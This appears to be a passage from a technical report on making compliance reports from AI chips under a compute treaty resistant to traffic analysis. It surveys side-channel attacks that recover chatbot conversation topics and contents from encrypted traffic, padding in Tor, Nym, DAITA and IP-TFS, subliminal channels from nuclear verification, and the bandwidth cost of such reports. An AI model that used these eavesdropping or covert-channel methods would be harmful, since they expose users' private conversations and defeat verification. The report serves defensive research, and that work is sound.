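McDonald and Bar Or considered sending at a constant rate but preferred packet injection because it does not delay the text. Such a delay hardly matters for a compliance report, because no reader is waiting for the next word.

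### What providers deployed

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI added an "obfuscation" field containing text of random length to its streamed responses. Microsoft copied this, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

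Microsoft says its own fix reduces the attack to a level that is "no longer a practical risk". The attack still scores 92.9%, but the claim is plausible if the eavesdropper is hunting for rare conversations. In the main tests, a model that scored 93.4% had a projected precision of 2.3% at 10% recall, so nearly all the conversations it flagged would have been false alarms. But an observer who watches one data centre for months can combine many pieces of weak evidence, so random padding that is good enough for a chatbot may be too weak for an AI chip.

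Other attacks recover more than the topic. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full defences in only one. The attacker uses the same application as the victim and stores thousands of conversations with their traffic. It then finds the stored conversations whose traffic looks most like the victim's, and a language model drafts and refines text that fits the observed pattern. On medical and legal applications, this recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. Such specialised applications are easier to attack because the range of likely conversations is narrow. The same would be true of compliance reports, whose format the treaty would publish.

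Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) show in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* why hiding one kind of feature at a time achieves so little. They ran ten open models on their own servers and trained a classifier to tell from the encrypted traffic which model was answering. The classifier was right 95.7% of the time with all 168 traffic features, 95.8% without the packet-size features, and 95.7% without the timing features. The remaining features, especially those describing bursts of packets, contained much the same information.

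They also recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, such as coding or contract analysis. Using all the features, the classifier identified the task in about 86% of cases. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. After they removed every feature based on the amount of data, the classifier was still right 54% to 59% of the time, because the timing of requests and pauses differs between tasks. Customer traffic of this kind would need its own protection, in addition to any protection for the compliance reports.

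### Full regularisation and partial measures

IOValve fixes the size, timing and number of transmissions together, so by design the traffic contains no signal that even a better classifier could detect. In tests, it slowed regular workloads by a few per cent and added an unreported amount of dummy traffic. Random padding, batching and packet injection are easier to add to an existing chatbot, but they lowered the attack's score on GPT-4o mini by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The two sets of results come from different kinds of traffic, and neither project measured the overhead of full regularisation on a chatbot.

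Existing DPUs already have the separate processor, memory and network connection that compliance reports would need, and many data centres have DPUs installed.

Neither study tested treaty reports or a defence against a hostile state with physical access to the hardware. Under a treaty, the prover would own the building and might have months alone with the device. If it extracted the encryption keys, it could tell dummy messages from real ones, spot an alarm and perhaps forge reports. A verifier would need assurance that the data is true and that it arrives, as well as confidentiality, but Lee and colleagues designed IOValve to protect only confidentiality.

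## Communication systems that use padding and fixed rates in service

Most public networks that disguise traffic avoid constant rates, because dummy messages cost money and people stop using slow services. The four systems below balance disguise, cost and speed differently. Tor is a volunteer-run network, and Nym is a commercial mix network. DAITA is an optional feature of Mullvad, a Swedish VPN service (a VPN carries a customer's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the company's server). IP-TFS is an internet standard for encrypted tunnels between fixed sites, such as two offices of one company.

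| System | Message size | When real data leaves | When dummies leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | Equal | At once | On idle links to the first relay, and while some connections are being set up |
| Nym | Equal | After random delays | At random times, all day |
| DAITA | Equal | On no fixed schedule | At irregular times |
| IP-TFS | Equal | In the next slot of a fixed schedule | In every slot without real data |

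IP-TFS is the closest match to a link between a data centre and a verifier, because in both cases the two ends are known, always on and accept dummy traffic.

### Why Tor does not send at a constant rate

Tor splits traffic into cells of about 512 bytes and sends them through a circuit of three relays, which are computers run by volunteers. The cells are all the same size, but an observer can still see their number and timing.

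The Tor Project's draft help page *Add "You should send padding so it's more secure."* gives three reasons against constant dummy traffic. One is that every user would have to send dummies, and the volunteers' relays already have little spare capacity. A rough calculation supports this. The Tor Project's *Connection-level padding* assumes 2.5 million daily users. If all of them were online at once and each received a steady megabit per second, the relays would have to carry 7,500 gigabits per second, because each circuit passes through three relays. *ActiveFlowMark* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the relays' combined bandwidth at about 1,050 gigabits per second.

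Users' computers would also have to send dummies all day, and the dummies would have to travel all the way to the website. Otherwise an observer could compare when a user is online with when traffic reaches the site. Few people leave their computers on permanently, and ordinary websites have no way to receive dummies.

Even permanent dummy traffic would not stop an attacker who briefly blocks or slows a user's traffic and looks for the same disturbance further along the path. In tests on Tor, Fan and colleagues detected deliberate changes in bandwidth at the far end, in data that included padded traffic.

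The first two reasons hardly apply to AI chips. A compliance report is tiny compared with a web page, the devices run all day, and the verifier can agree to receive dummy reports. The third reason matters less than it does for Tor, because everyone already knows where the reports are going. An attacker who slows the connection can still delay the reports, but learns nothing about the workload as long as the sender's reaction doesn't depend on it.

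Tor's developers have also ruled out delaying real data. A defence can save bandwidth by sending more slowly than the circuit allows, so that some real data is always waiting and few slots need dummies. Perry and Kadianakis, in *Circuit Padding Developer Documentation*, object that a fast relay carries hundreds of thousands of circuits and could run out of memory. If 300,000 circuits each had 100 cells waiting, the queues would use 15 gigabytes. They also prefer adding dummies to adding delay because bandwidth keeps getting cheaper while the speed of light stays the same.

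Part of this objection is out of date, but the objection to slower browsing still stands. Perry and Kadianakis wrote that Tor lacked congestion control, so relays could not signal senders to slow down when queues grew. The Tor Project's *Arti 2.5.0 released* announced in 2026 that standard builds of Arti, its new software, now enable congestion control.

Delay matters much less for machines that report on a timetable. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, uses computers called validators to send signed votes at publicly known times. An attacker who finds a validator's internet address could knock it offline just before its turn. *Evaluating Tor-based Location Privacy for Ethereum Validators* (2026) reports that sending ten validators' messages through Tor on a test network added an average of 0.61 seconds, which would be negligible for an hourly compliance report. But Tor would not hide a facility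 from a verifier that watched both ends of the connection.

### The padding that Tor does use

Tor uses dummy traffic for two narrow purposes, one of which is to make internet providers' records less detailed. Many providers keep flow records, which list who exchanged data with whom, when, and how many bytes. A typical router closes a record after 15 seconds of silence, or after 30 minutes if the connection stays busy, so someone who reads for a minute between clicks leaves a separate record for each click.

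To prevent this, the user's software and the first relay each set a random timer of 1.5 to 9.5 seconds when the link goes idle, and send a dummy cell if the timer runs out. The Tor Project found no router that closes a record after less than ten seconds of inactivity, so the records merge into one per half hour. According to the Tor Project, the first relay can recognise the dummy cells, but someone watching the link cannot.

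The Tor Project calculates that an idle link carries one dummy packet every 5.5 seconds on average, or 103 bytes per second for both directions combined. This adds up to 309 kilobytes over the 50 minutes that an unused connection typically lasts. Phones can use a reduced setting that sends 69 kilobytes.

This gives an observer with only the flow records about as little timing information as a half-hourly batch would, but an observer who records every packet can still see each burst of browsing. A treaty would need protection against packet recording, because an intelligence service could tap the line.

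Tor also disguises the first steps of connecting to an onion service, a website reachable only through Tor, because they produce an unusual sequence of cells. According to the Tor Project's *Circuit-level padding*, dummy cells make the first ten cells match ordinary browsing in number and direction, but not in timing. One type of circuit needs about 11 dummy cells and another needs four.

The software behind this extends the design of WTF-PAD, the defence that *Deep Fingerprinting* defeated in 2018. Tor uses it for a much easier task, since it only has to disguise a short, predictable exchange. In October 2025, *Arti 1.6.0 released* (wesleyac, 2025) announced experimental support for circuit padding in Arti too. CyberInsider's *Tor's Rust rewrite Arti gets smarter and safer in 1.6.0 update* reports that Arti's padding uses Maybenot, a framework for writing padding rules.

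Small amounts of padding may not achieve much against an observer at both ends. *Random chaff*, a 2009 post to a Tor mailing list, points out that if an attacker needs one second of traffic to match sender and receiver, forcing it to collect another half second barely helps. The post accepts that constant-rate traffic would prevent such matching, but at a high cost. Tor's choice not to use constant rates is therefore evidence about what its volunteers can afford, but not much evidence about whether constant rates work.

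### Random delays in Loopix and Nym

Loopix, a mix network design that Piotrowska and colleagues published in 2017, accepts some delay in exchange for stronger protection. Nym is based on it. A message travels as follows:

1. The user's software sends packets at random moments, at a fixed average rate. Each packet carries a real message if one is waiting and is a dummy if not.
2. The packet passes through three layers of mixes, using one mix in each layer.
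3. Each mix holds the packet for a random time, which the sender has chosen in advance, and then forwards it.

Some dummy packets loop back to their sender. If they stop arriving, the sender knows something is blocking its traffic. An observer sees the same random stream of packets whether or not the user is writing to anyone.

The delays follow an exponential distribution, like the gaps between dummies in FitProbRate, so every packet in the mix is equally likely to leave next, however long it has waited. The protection therefore depends on how many packets the mix holds, which on average is the arrival rate multiplied by the average delay. At 1,000 packets per second and an average delay of 0.1 seconds, a mix holds about 100 packets. At ten packets per second and the same delay, it holds about one, which gives almost no protection. To hold 100 at that rate, it would have to delay packets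 by an average of ten seconds.

Piotrowska's 2021 simulations used an average delay of 0.1 seconds per mix, so three mixes add 0.3 seconds on average. About 5% of packets take longer than 0.63 seconds, one in 360 takes longer than a second, and the delay has no upper limit. These figures leave out the time for encryption and for travel between the mixes. They are also based on a simulation setting, not on measurements of the Nym network today.

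The bandwidth overhead depends mostly on how many real messages the user sends. Software that sends one packet per second sends 86,400 a day. If 500 of them carry real messages, it sends about 172 dummy packets for each real one.

Nym's VPN app offers a faster mode that bypasses the mixes, for customers who don't want to wait. For compliance reports, the average delay from mixing would be harmless, and the lack of an upper limit on it could be managed because delays of more than a few seconds would be extremely rare. But a fixed schedule would be simpler and would guarantee a deadline.

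### Mullvad's DAITA

Mullvad introduced DAITA (Defence against AI-guided Traffic Analysis) in 2024. It makes all packets in the VPN tunnel the same size, and both the customer's device and Mullvad's server add dummy packets, some in response to real traffic. The rules for sending dummy packets run on Maybenot, the framework that Arti later adopted. DAITA hides less than sending packets at a constant rate would, because heavy use still produces more packets than light use.

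Mullvad released a second version in 2025, which the company says sends fewer dummy packets and uses many padding patterns, chosen separately for different connections. This should make attacks harder, because a classifier trained on one pattern may do badly on another. But an attacker can subscribe to the service and train on many patterns, just as a treaty party could train on reports from its own devices.

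Mullvad can measure the lower overhead on its own servers, but not the protection. Eavesdropping leaves no trace on the network, so an operator learns from years of service how fast, reliable and expensive a system is, but almost nothing about how often an eavesdropper has defeated it. AI companies served chatbots to millions of people before researchers showed that eavesdroppers could infer conversation topics from the packets. A large customer base doesn't show that DAITA is secure, and a decade without a known leak wouldn't show that a reporting system is.

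### How IP-TFS fills its packets

*RFC 9347*, by Hopps, sets a standard for tunnels that send packets of one size at a constant rate. It builds on IPsec, a widely used family of standards for encrypting traffic between networks. IPsec already allowed padding and dummy packets, but each outer packet could carry only one original packet, so a 40-byte message in a 1,500-byte packet wasted almost all the space.

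IP-TFS packs several small packets into one outer packet and splits large ones across several. It adds padding only when there is nothing left to send. One of Hopps's examples has packets of 750, 750, 60, 240 and 3,000 bytes waiting, and each outer packet has room for 1,400 bytes:

| Outer packet | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | The first 750-byte packet and 650 bytes of the second |
| 2 | The last 100 bytes of the second, the 60-byte and 240-byte packets, and 1,000 bytes of the largest |
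| 3 | The next 1,400 bytes of the largest |
| 4 | The last 600 bytes of the largest and 800 bytes of padding |

Each outer packet starts with a number that shows where the next original packet begins, so the receiver can find its place again if an outer packet is lost. Losing the second outer packet would still leave four of the five originals incomplete. A sender can avoid splitting an important message, such as an alarm, by padding out the current packet and putting the whole message in the next one.

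The sender can also insert an outer packet full of padding between two pieces of a split packet, so it can always send something on time, even if the next piece is not ready. Otherwise a busy device might miss slots that an idle one would fill.

Hopps calculated the overhead for a tunnel with 1,500-byte packets:

| Size of original packets | Older IPsec padding | IP-TFS |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bytes | 3,515% | 4% |
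| 576 bytes | 151% | 4% |
| 1,442 bytes | 0.3% | 4% |
| 1,500 bytes | 100% | 4% |

These are calculations, not measurements from working networks, and the 4% applies only when the tunnel is full. If real data fills a tenth of the tunnel's capacity, the tunnel sends more than ten times as much data as necessary.

In the third row, the original packets almost exactly fill the outer ones, and the older method is slightly more efficient. It is also much simpler. This case matters for AI chips because a treaty could set the length of a report to fit the outer packet, so the devices would not need to pack or split reports. IP-TFS would be more useful for a line that also carried challenges, software updates and audit records of many different sizes.

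### Congestion and reserved bandwidth

The operator chooses a bandwidth and a packet size for the tunnel, and dividing the bandwidth by the packet size gives the sending rate. At 10 megabits per second and 1,500 bytes per packet, the tunnel sends 833 packets per second in each direction, or 108 gigabytes a day, whether or not anyone uses it. Each direction can have its own rate.

In one of the standard's two modes, the rate never changes, even if the network is losing packets. Because this could crowd out other people's traffic, the standard allows it only where the user controls the whole path and can guarantee the bandwidth. It also recommends a circuit breaker, which shuts the tunnel down if heavy losses persist.

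In the second mode, the tunnel slows down when packets go missing. The standard leaves the method open but gives an example. If *R* is the time in seconds for a packet to reach the other end and a reply to return, and *p* is the rate of losses, the number of packets per second is

1 / (*R* × [√(2*p*/3) + 12*p* × √(3*p*/8) × (1 + 32*p*<sup>2</sup>)]).

With a round trip of 0.1 seconds, this allows 384 packets per second when *p* is 0.1%, but only 112 when it is 1%. Anyone watching can see the rate change. Hopps finds this acceptable as long as the traffic inside the tunnel does not affect congestion outside it, and recommends considering the constant mode if the traffic might do so.

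A data centre and a foreign verifier would rarely control every cable between them. They could lease a line with guaranteed capacity and use the constant mode, or use the public internet and the second mode. The public internet looks workable because the reports need so little bandwidth. If the tunnel were limited to one packet every 0.1 seconds in each direction, the standard's method would put the round trip at 0.2 seconds or more. At 0.2 seconds, the formula would not require a slower rate until losses reached about 9%, so on most days the stream would be constant in practice. An attacker could slow it by dropping packets, but would see only the effect of its own interference.

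Slow tunnels also take longer to detect lost packets. By default, a receiver may wait for three more packets before treating a missing one as lost. This takes 0.3 seconds at ten packets per second but three minutes at one packet per minute, and other messages may be held up behind the missing packet during that time. Hopps recommends using a timer to shorten the wait.

Routers can mark packets to warn of congestion, and these marks are a possible covert channel because IPsec does not protect them. Hopps therefore says in the standard that they should be off by default. A prover worried about leaks from a monitoring device would want them off permanently.

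### What the available software does

Linux supports only part of the IP-TFS standard. *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, from the documentation of the popular open-source IPsec program strongSwan, explains that Linux has supported packing and splitting packets since version 6.14 and strongSwan since version 6.0.2. But Linux does not yet send at a constant rate or pad small packets, so its users can use the new mode to save bandwidth but not yet to hide their traffic patterns.

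strongSwan's settings could mislead an operator. The option for the new mode, "iptfs", does not provide the traffic flow security it is named after and cannot run together with the older padding, so an operator who switched from that padding to the new mode would lose protection. If the other end does not support the new mode, strongSwan automatically falls back to an ordinary tunnel.

Engineers building a treaty device on this software would have to add the constant rate and padding themselves. They should also disable the fallback and have the device refuse any connection without the agreed mode, as the standard permits. Otherwise, a wrong setting at one end could expose the workload while the reports kept arriving as normal.

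## Reporting by monitoring equipment under nuclear and arms agreements

Nuclear arms control raised a similar problem decades earlier. A state had to let equipment on its soil report to a rival without revealing more than the two had agreed to share. The designers of these monitoring systems worried mainly about forged data and smuggled secrets. Some systems also hid the timing and number of messages, apparently as a by-product.

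### Counting missiles without locating them

In 1978 the United States considered a scheme that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them, according to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998). Gustavus Simmons was a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops US nuclear weapons. In the chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), the security engineer Ross Anderson writes that giant trucks would move 100 missiles at random among the silos, and that nobody watching could tell a loaded truck from an empty one. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to hit all 1,000 silos to destroy the missiles in a surprise attack.

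The Soviet Union needed proof that no more than 100 of the 1,000 American silos held missiles. Each silo would hold a Soviet sensor package that detected whether a missile was present, signed the result and sent it to Moscow through an American monitoring facility. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited* (2018) adds that Moscow could query every silo, and that each package had a serial number that only the Americans could match to a location. If more than 100 signed replies in a full round reported a missile, the United States had broken the limit.

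The Soviet Union needed a signature that it could check and the United States could not forge. The reply also had to leave out the silo's location, because the trucks were used to hide which silos held missiles.

Every silo answered every query, so full and empty silos produced the same traffic. A sensor that sent a message only when a missile arrived would have revealed the move. The designers probably chose to query every silo to get a complete count, so the uniform traffic looks like a by-product. The empty truck journeys, by contrast, were a deliberate disguise and worked like dummy messages.

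ScienceBlogs reports a reader's objection that SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty, did not require cuts in Minuteman missiles, and suggests that Simmons may have confused them with the newer MX. DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* describes MX shelters with viewing ports in the roof, through which Soviet satellites could see that no missile was inside. The United States never carried out the plan to move missiles among the silos, and Simmons attributed this to its high cost.

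According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a later missile treaty relied on samples. The Russians could name 20 silos, and the Americans would uncover them for the satellites. This is simpler but gives a rougher count. If the Minuteman field held 100 missiles, 20 open silos would show two on average, and if it held 200, they would show four. But even with only 100 missiles, a sample would show four or more about one time in eight.

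### Why a few hidden bits mattered

Ten bits have 1,024 possible values, enough to identify any of the 1,000 silos. Simmons realised that a signature could carry those bits undetected.

Many signature schemes mix a fresh random number into each signature, so the same message has many valid signatures. A dishonest device can try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature encode the silo's number. In *The Newton Channel*, Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues estimate that this takes about a thousand tries on average. The signature is still valid, and the Americans could not tell that the device had chosen it to send the silo's number. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

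Even one hidden bit per message could be enough. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a system in which a device can encrypt a message with either of two secret keys, and a single public key decrypts both ciphertexts to the same message. The host state decrypts the ciphertext, finds the message it expected and forwards the ciphertext. The receiver also learns one bit from which secret key the device used.

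At that rate, ten rounds of queries would reveal the number of every silo, if each sensor could determine its location. Moving the missiles afterwards would not help, because the sensors stayed in place. Once Moscow could match serial numbers to silos, every later round would show where all 100 missiles were. A chip that reports under a permanent code name has the same weakness, because the verifier needs to discover its location only once.

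The National Security Agency, which had helped develop the scheme, thought the flaw would be easy to prevent in practice. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends signatures that involve no random choice, and chip reports would need similar protection.

The silo scheme is less useful for alarms. The host had to be able to read every message, and Simmons explains that it could do so before forwarding anything by using a public decryption key. That check protects the host's secrets, but it would also let a prover see any alarm that one of its chips had raised.

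There is also more to report about a chip than there was about a silo. The single fact reported about a silo could change only when a truck arrived, while a chip's workload can change within a minute. Honest reports alone therefore reveal far more about a chip.

### Snapshots and lasting records

A later Sandia study, *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost, 2000), shows how much the number of checks depends on what each check can detect. It compared ways to make sure that Russia did not put warheads back on 154 deactivated SS-18 missiles, assuming that reloading one missile took 12 hours and that Russia could reload eight a day.

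A satellite picture can reveal reloading only if it is taken while the reloading is in progress. Reloading 30 missiles takes 360 of the 1.35 million silo-hours in a year, so a picture of a random silo at a random time has about a 1 in 3,700 chance of showing it. Edenburn and Trost estimated that the United States would need 9,000 pictures a year for a 90% chance of discovering the violation before Russia had reloaded 30 missiles.

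An on-site inspection can find a reloaded missile any time after it was reloaded, so 2,000 inspections a year would give the same chance of finding one. A tamper-protected sensor on the silo door could replace the warhead count, because it records whether anyone has opened the door since the last visit.

The host can predict when a satellite will pass. To keep Russia from planning its work around the gaps, Edenburn and Trost required a satellite to come within view of each silo at least every 12 hours. They also considered door sensors that report remotely. They called monitoring "continuous" if checks were less than 12 hours apart.

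A fixed reporting schedule for chips has the same weakness if each report is a snapshot. If a chip reports every hour on whether it is busy at that moment, it could stop just before the hour and resume just after. A running total of operations would reveal this, as the door sensor does, because each report includes everything the chip did since the last one. Twelve hours was a sensible limit for warheads because cranes and crews are slow, but chips have no comparable minimum because they can start a forbidden job in seconds.

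### Mailbox declarations

At some nuclear fuel plants, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use a method that separates the time when the operator commits itself from the time when it discloses anything. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, proposed extending it to plants that enrich uranium. It works as follows:

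1. Every day the operator enters a declaration into a "mailbox", a secure, tamper-resistant computer. At an enrichment plant, the declaration gives the weight and contents of each uranium cylinder.
2. The operator keeps each cylinder on site for an agreed number of days.
3. Inspectors arrive at random times and at short notice, open the mailbox, and weigh and sample some of the declared cylinders.

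The operator files a declaration without knowing whether anyone will check it, and cannot change it once the inspectors arrive. The IAEA can therefore discourage false declarations without reading them every day.

The holding time gives inspectors something to check, but it ties up the operator's stock. Boyer and colleagues calculated combinations of visit frequency and holding time that would give at least a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium within a year, the IAEA's goal for such material. The operator would have to hold each cylinder for 32 days with six visits a year, 20 days with ten visits, 14 days with 14 visits, and 11 days with 18 visits.

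An operator might also enrich uranium that it never declared. Boyer and colleagues proposed that operators enter the time when they connect or disconnect each cylinder, almost as it happens, so that inspectors could look for cylinders missing from the list. If undeclared cylinders are present on *d* days out of *D*, then *r* random visits find them with probability

1 − (1 − *d*/*D*)<sup>*r*</sup>.

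In the example, a plant hides a fifth of its capacity and needs 19 days to make the 75 kilograms. It avoids the 14-day annual stocktaking, which leaves 351 days. Thirteen visits give a 51% chance of detection. By the same formula, a 90% chance would require 42 visits.

Thirteen random visits in a year would have a 91% chance of including at least one during the example facility's 61-day training run. For a forbidden job that lasted an hour, the chance would be about 0.15%. Inspectors might miss even the long run if the prover paused it when they announced themselves. To counter this kind of evasion, Boyer and colleagues proposed cameras to catch an operator removing cylinders between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival. But a prover could stop a computing job much faster than a plant could remove a cylinder, and camera footage would not show that the job had stopped.

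A mailbox for chips would therefore have to hold records made automatically while the job ran. Each entry would be a signed hash, as in Cankaya's design, and the prover would have to keep the matching data, as the enrichment plant keeps its cylinders. Inspectors can still weigh a cylinder weeks later, but if the prover deletes the data, they cannot check the hash and know only that the data is missing.

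Inspectors read the basic form of the mailbox on site, so an outside observer has no traffic to analyse. This appears to be a by-product of a method meant to make each visit more effective. If the operator's entries went straight to IAEA headquarters, the daily declarations would follow a fixed schedule, but the timing of the entries for connecting and disconnecting cylinders would reveal the plant's activity.

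### Remote transmission to the IAEA

The IAEA also receives data directly from equipment in nuclear facilities. According to an IAEA leaflet, the amount of nuclear material the agency has to check grew by nearly a quarter from 2010 to 2018, but its budget did not keep pace. Smartt attributes the rapid growth of remote transmission to savings in inspection effort and cost in *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards*. Smartt does not give hiding traffic patterns as a reason, and any such protection would be a by-product.

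The protection would depend on the equipment. If a camera sent a picture every few minutes, its traffic would not reveal when something moved in front of it, but only if all its files were the same size. Video compression usually produces larger files when there is more movement. If a seal sent a message only when somebody broke it, anyone watching the traffic could tell when that happened.

The remote link can fail during a war. Data from Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant stopped reaching the IAEA on 30 May 2022, and Modern Power Systems' *Zaporizhzhya date link restored* reports that the agency and the plant's Ukrainian operator needed almost two weeks to restore the link. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, welcomed the repair but stressed that inspectors still had to visit as soon as possible, because they could not verify the nuclear material remotely.

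Inspectors can still measure uranium after such a gap, but a finished computation may leave no trace. If the example facility stopped reporting for 13 days, its 100,000 chips could do 31 million chip-hours of unreported work, almost as much as the entire 61-day training run. Each device would need to keep a running total during an outage and report it when the link returned, so that the verifier would still learn of the work, though late.

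### Continuous data from the test-ban network

The closest existing parallel to constant-rate compliance reporting is the network that monitors for nuclear tests. According to *The International Monitoring System*, from the test-ban treaty's organisation (CTBTO), the complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. About 90% of these facilities already work and provide a steady flow of real-time data. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

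Many stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and stream the measurements to a data centre in Vienna. They send data whether or not anything has exploded, so an observer can't detect an explosion just by seeing that a station is sending. Analysts need the unbroken record to find faint signals and to tell explosions from earthquakes, so here too the steady traffic is a by-product. If a station compresses its data, a strong earthquake will still show in the traffic as longer messages, but this does little harm because earthquakes aren't secret.

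According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, auxiliary seismic stations send data only on request. A request suggests that analysts have noticed something they want to examine more closely, and an unscheduled challenge to an AI facility would suggest the same about the verifier.

Staff in Vienna watch large screens that use colours to show which data have arrived and which are missing. They analyse every failure and start work on a repair. According to Han, Campus and colleagues in *State of Health Monitoring of the IMS Network*, the staff can also check the condition of individual components at a station. Their performance statistics include the percentage of data that arrived, with separate figures for authenticated and unauthenticated data, and the percentage that arrived on time. A seismologist may be able to use a recording without a valid signature, but a verifier could not rely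 on an unsigned report from a prover's chip.

Bianchi and Pereira, who work for the test-ban organisation, report that auxiliary stations can stay out of service for a long time when the host country cannot afford the maintenance, because the organisation can give only limited financial help. An AI treaty would need to settle in advance who pays for repairs and how quickly they must happen, because otherwise a prover could blame any long gap in reporting on its budget.

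Earlier engineers had designed seismic sensors for the test sites themselves, where they expected the host to cheat. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a steel tube of instruments, lowered into a drill hole and covered with concrete, so that the instruments would probably detect any attempt to reach them. Each package produced about 10<sup>8</sup> bits a day, or 1,200 bits per second, and signed them. Only after both sides had sealed the package did it generate its signing key. If an official had held the key, a state could have disowned a damaging message by claiming that the official had defected and forged it. To guard against hidden functions, one side could build several packages and let the other take some apart.

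Such care is practical for a few hundred stations but would be difficult for the 100,000 chips in one building. If 99% of the chips' reports arrived on time, 1,000 would be missing in every round, too many for a control room to investigate individually. The verifier would need automatic rules to separate ordinary faults from suspicious patterns, such as a whole group of chips that stops reporting at once. Missing data from one seismic station also matters less, because a large explosion shakes the ground at many stations. But if a chip's reports go missing, its neighbours' reports may show nothing about what it was computing.

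## What such reporting would cost in bandwidth and complexity for AI chips

All 100,000 chips in the example facility could send padded reports every hour over a single slow home internet connection. Keeping the reports on schedule would be harder, because chips fail, clocks drift and engineers replace hardware. The two sides would also have to agree on what goes into the padding, because a monitoring device could use it to leak secrets.

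### Bandwidth

Suppose each chip sends a 4,096-byte message in every reporting interval, *T*. One round of reports comes to

100,000 × 4,096 × 8 = 3.28 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits,

and dividing by *T* gives the average rate.

| Reporting interval | Average rate | Data per day | Data per year | Compared with the facility's other outgoing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.91 Mbit/s | 9.8 GB | 3.6 TB | 0.0003% |
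| One minute | 55 Mbit/s | 590 GB | 215 TB | 0.02% |
| One second | 3.3 Gbit/s | 35 TB | 12,900 TB | 1% |

The last column assumes a facility that serves chatbots at full capacity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al.) estimates that 100,000 chips would send out about 40 gigabytes per second in that case. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that the provider wraps every token in its own 200-byte message. A facility that only trained models would send far less, so the reports would make up a larger share of its traffic.

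Storage is cheap too. The verifier could keep a year of hourly reports on one 28-terabyte disk, which costs €500 at the paper's price. A year of reports would need eight disks if they were sent every minute, and 462 if they were sent every second, at a cost of €231,000.

The rates in the table are averages. If every chip reported at the same moment each hour, a 100-megabit line would need 33 seconds to send all the reports. Giving each chip its own slot, one every 36 milliseconds, avoids this burst. Each message also needs three standard 1,500-byte packets, which adds about 10% to the traffic. Reporting need not slow the chips' own work. IOValve's overhead of a few per cent came from shaping the data that servers exchange, and a reporting system can leave that data alone.

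### What fills the message

A report needs far less than 4,096 bytes. The field sizes below are assumptions that add up to the 332-byte report used earlier.

| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Chip's identifier | 16 |
| Report number | 8 |
| Running total of operations | 16 |
| Status flags | 4 |
| Firmware measurement | 48 |
| Hash of the list of model snapshots | 32 |
| Hash of the previous report | 32 |
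| 25 fault counters | 100 |
| Signature | 48 |
| Data needed for encryption | 28 |
| Padding | 3,764 |

The running total takes 16 bytes because an 8-byte counter would overflow after 13 hours at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Each report also includes a hash of the previous one, so the prover cannot remove a report without visibly breaking the chain.

Padding makes up 92% of each 4,096-byte message. Shrinking messages to 512 bytes would cut every rate in the first table to an eighth. The main reason to keep the larger size is to leave room for longer signatures. ML-DSA, a US signature standard designed to resist quantum computers, produces signatures of 3,309 bytes at its middle setting, and a report with such a signature would still fit into 4,096 bytes.

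### One report for the whole site

A facility could instead send one report that covers all its chips. A device on site would collect the chips' reports and add up their operations. It would also hash the reports in pairs, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one hash remained. The final hash of this structure, called a Merkle tree, commits the prover to all 100,000 reports. To check one of them, the verifier would need only that report and 17 hashes totaling 544 bytes.

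| Arrangement | Size of one round | Hourly | Every minute | Every second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report per chip | 410 MB | 0.91 Mbit/s | 55 Mbit/s | 3.3 Gbit/s |
| One site report with a status bit for each chip | 16,384 bytes | 36 bit/s | 2.2 kbit/s | 131 kbit/s |
| One site report with totals only | 4,096 bytes | 9 bit/s | 546 bit/s | 33 kbit/s |

The verifier would check a random sample of the reports that stay on site. Cankaya calculates that 300 checks have a 95% chance of exposing a flaw that affects 1% of the records, using the same formula that gives the odds for random visits to an enrichment plant. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the facility.

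A site report also gives the verifier less information about individual jobs, which the prover will like. But if the device that compiles it breaks, the whole facility stops reporting, so the site would need a spare. If the report contains only totals, the verifier cannot see which chips have stopped reporting. The version with a status bit for each chip fixes this and uses very little extra bandwidth.

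For network taps, the bandwidth depends on how much traffic each hash covers. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, the taps hash each of 200 million messages per second separately, which would produce 51 gigabits of hashes per second. This would also be insecure, because if each message contains one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier can hash all the possibilities in advance and look up which token was sent. Cankaya and colleagues suggest hashing 100 messages together, which makes guessing infeasible and cuts the rate to about 0.5 gigabits per second.

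That rate would still rise and fall with demand. A tap that sent one hash per second, whatever the traffic, would hide the changes. If each tap covered a pod of 256 chips, the facility would send only 100 kilobits per second. But if the verifier later challenged a hash, the prover would have to supply all the traffic it covered. According to Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, such a pod can produce 385,000 tokens per second, so a single hash could cover 96 megabytes of tokens and their packaging. How much traffic each hash should cover is still an open question.

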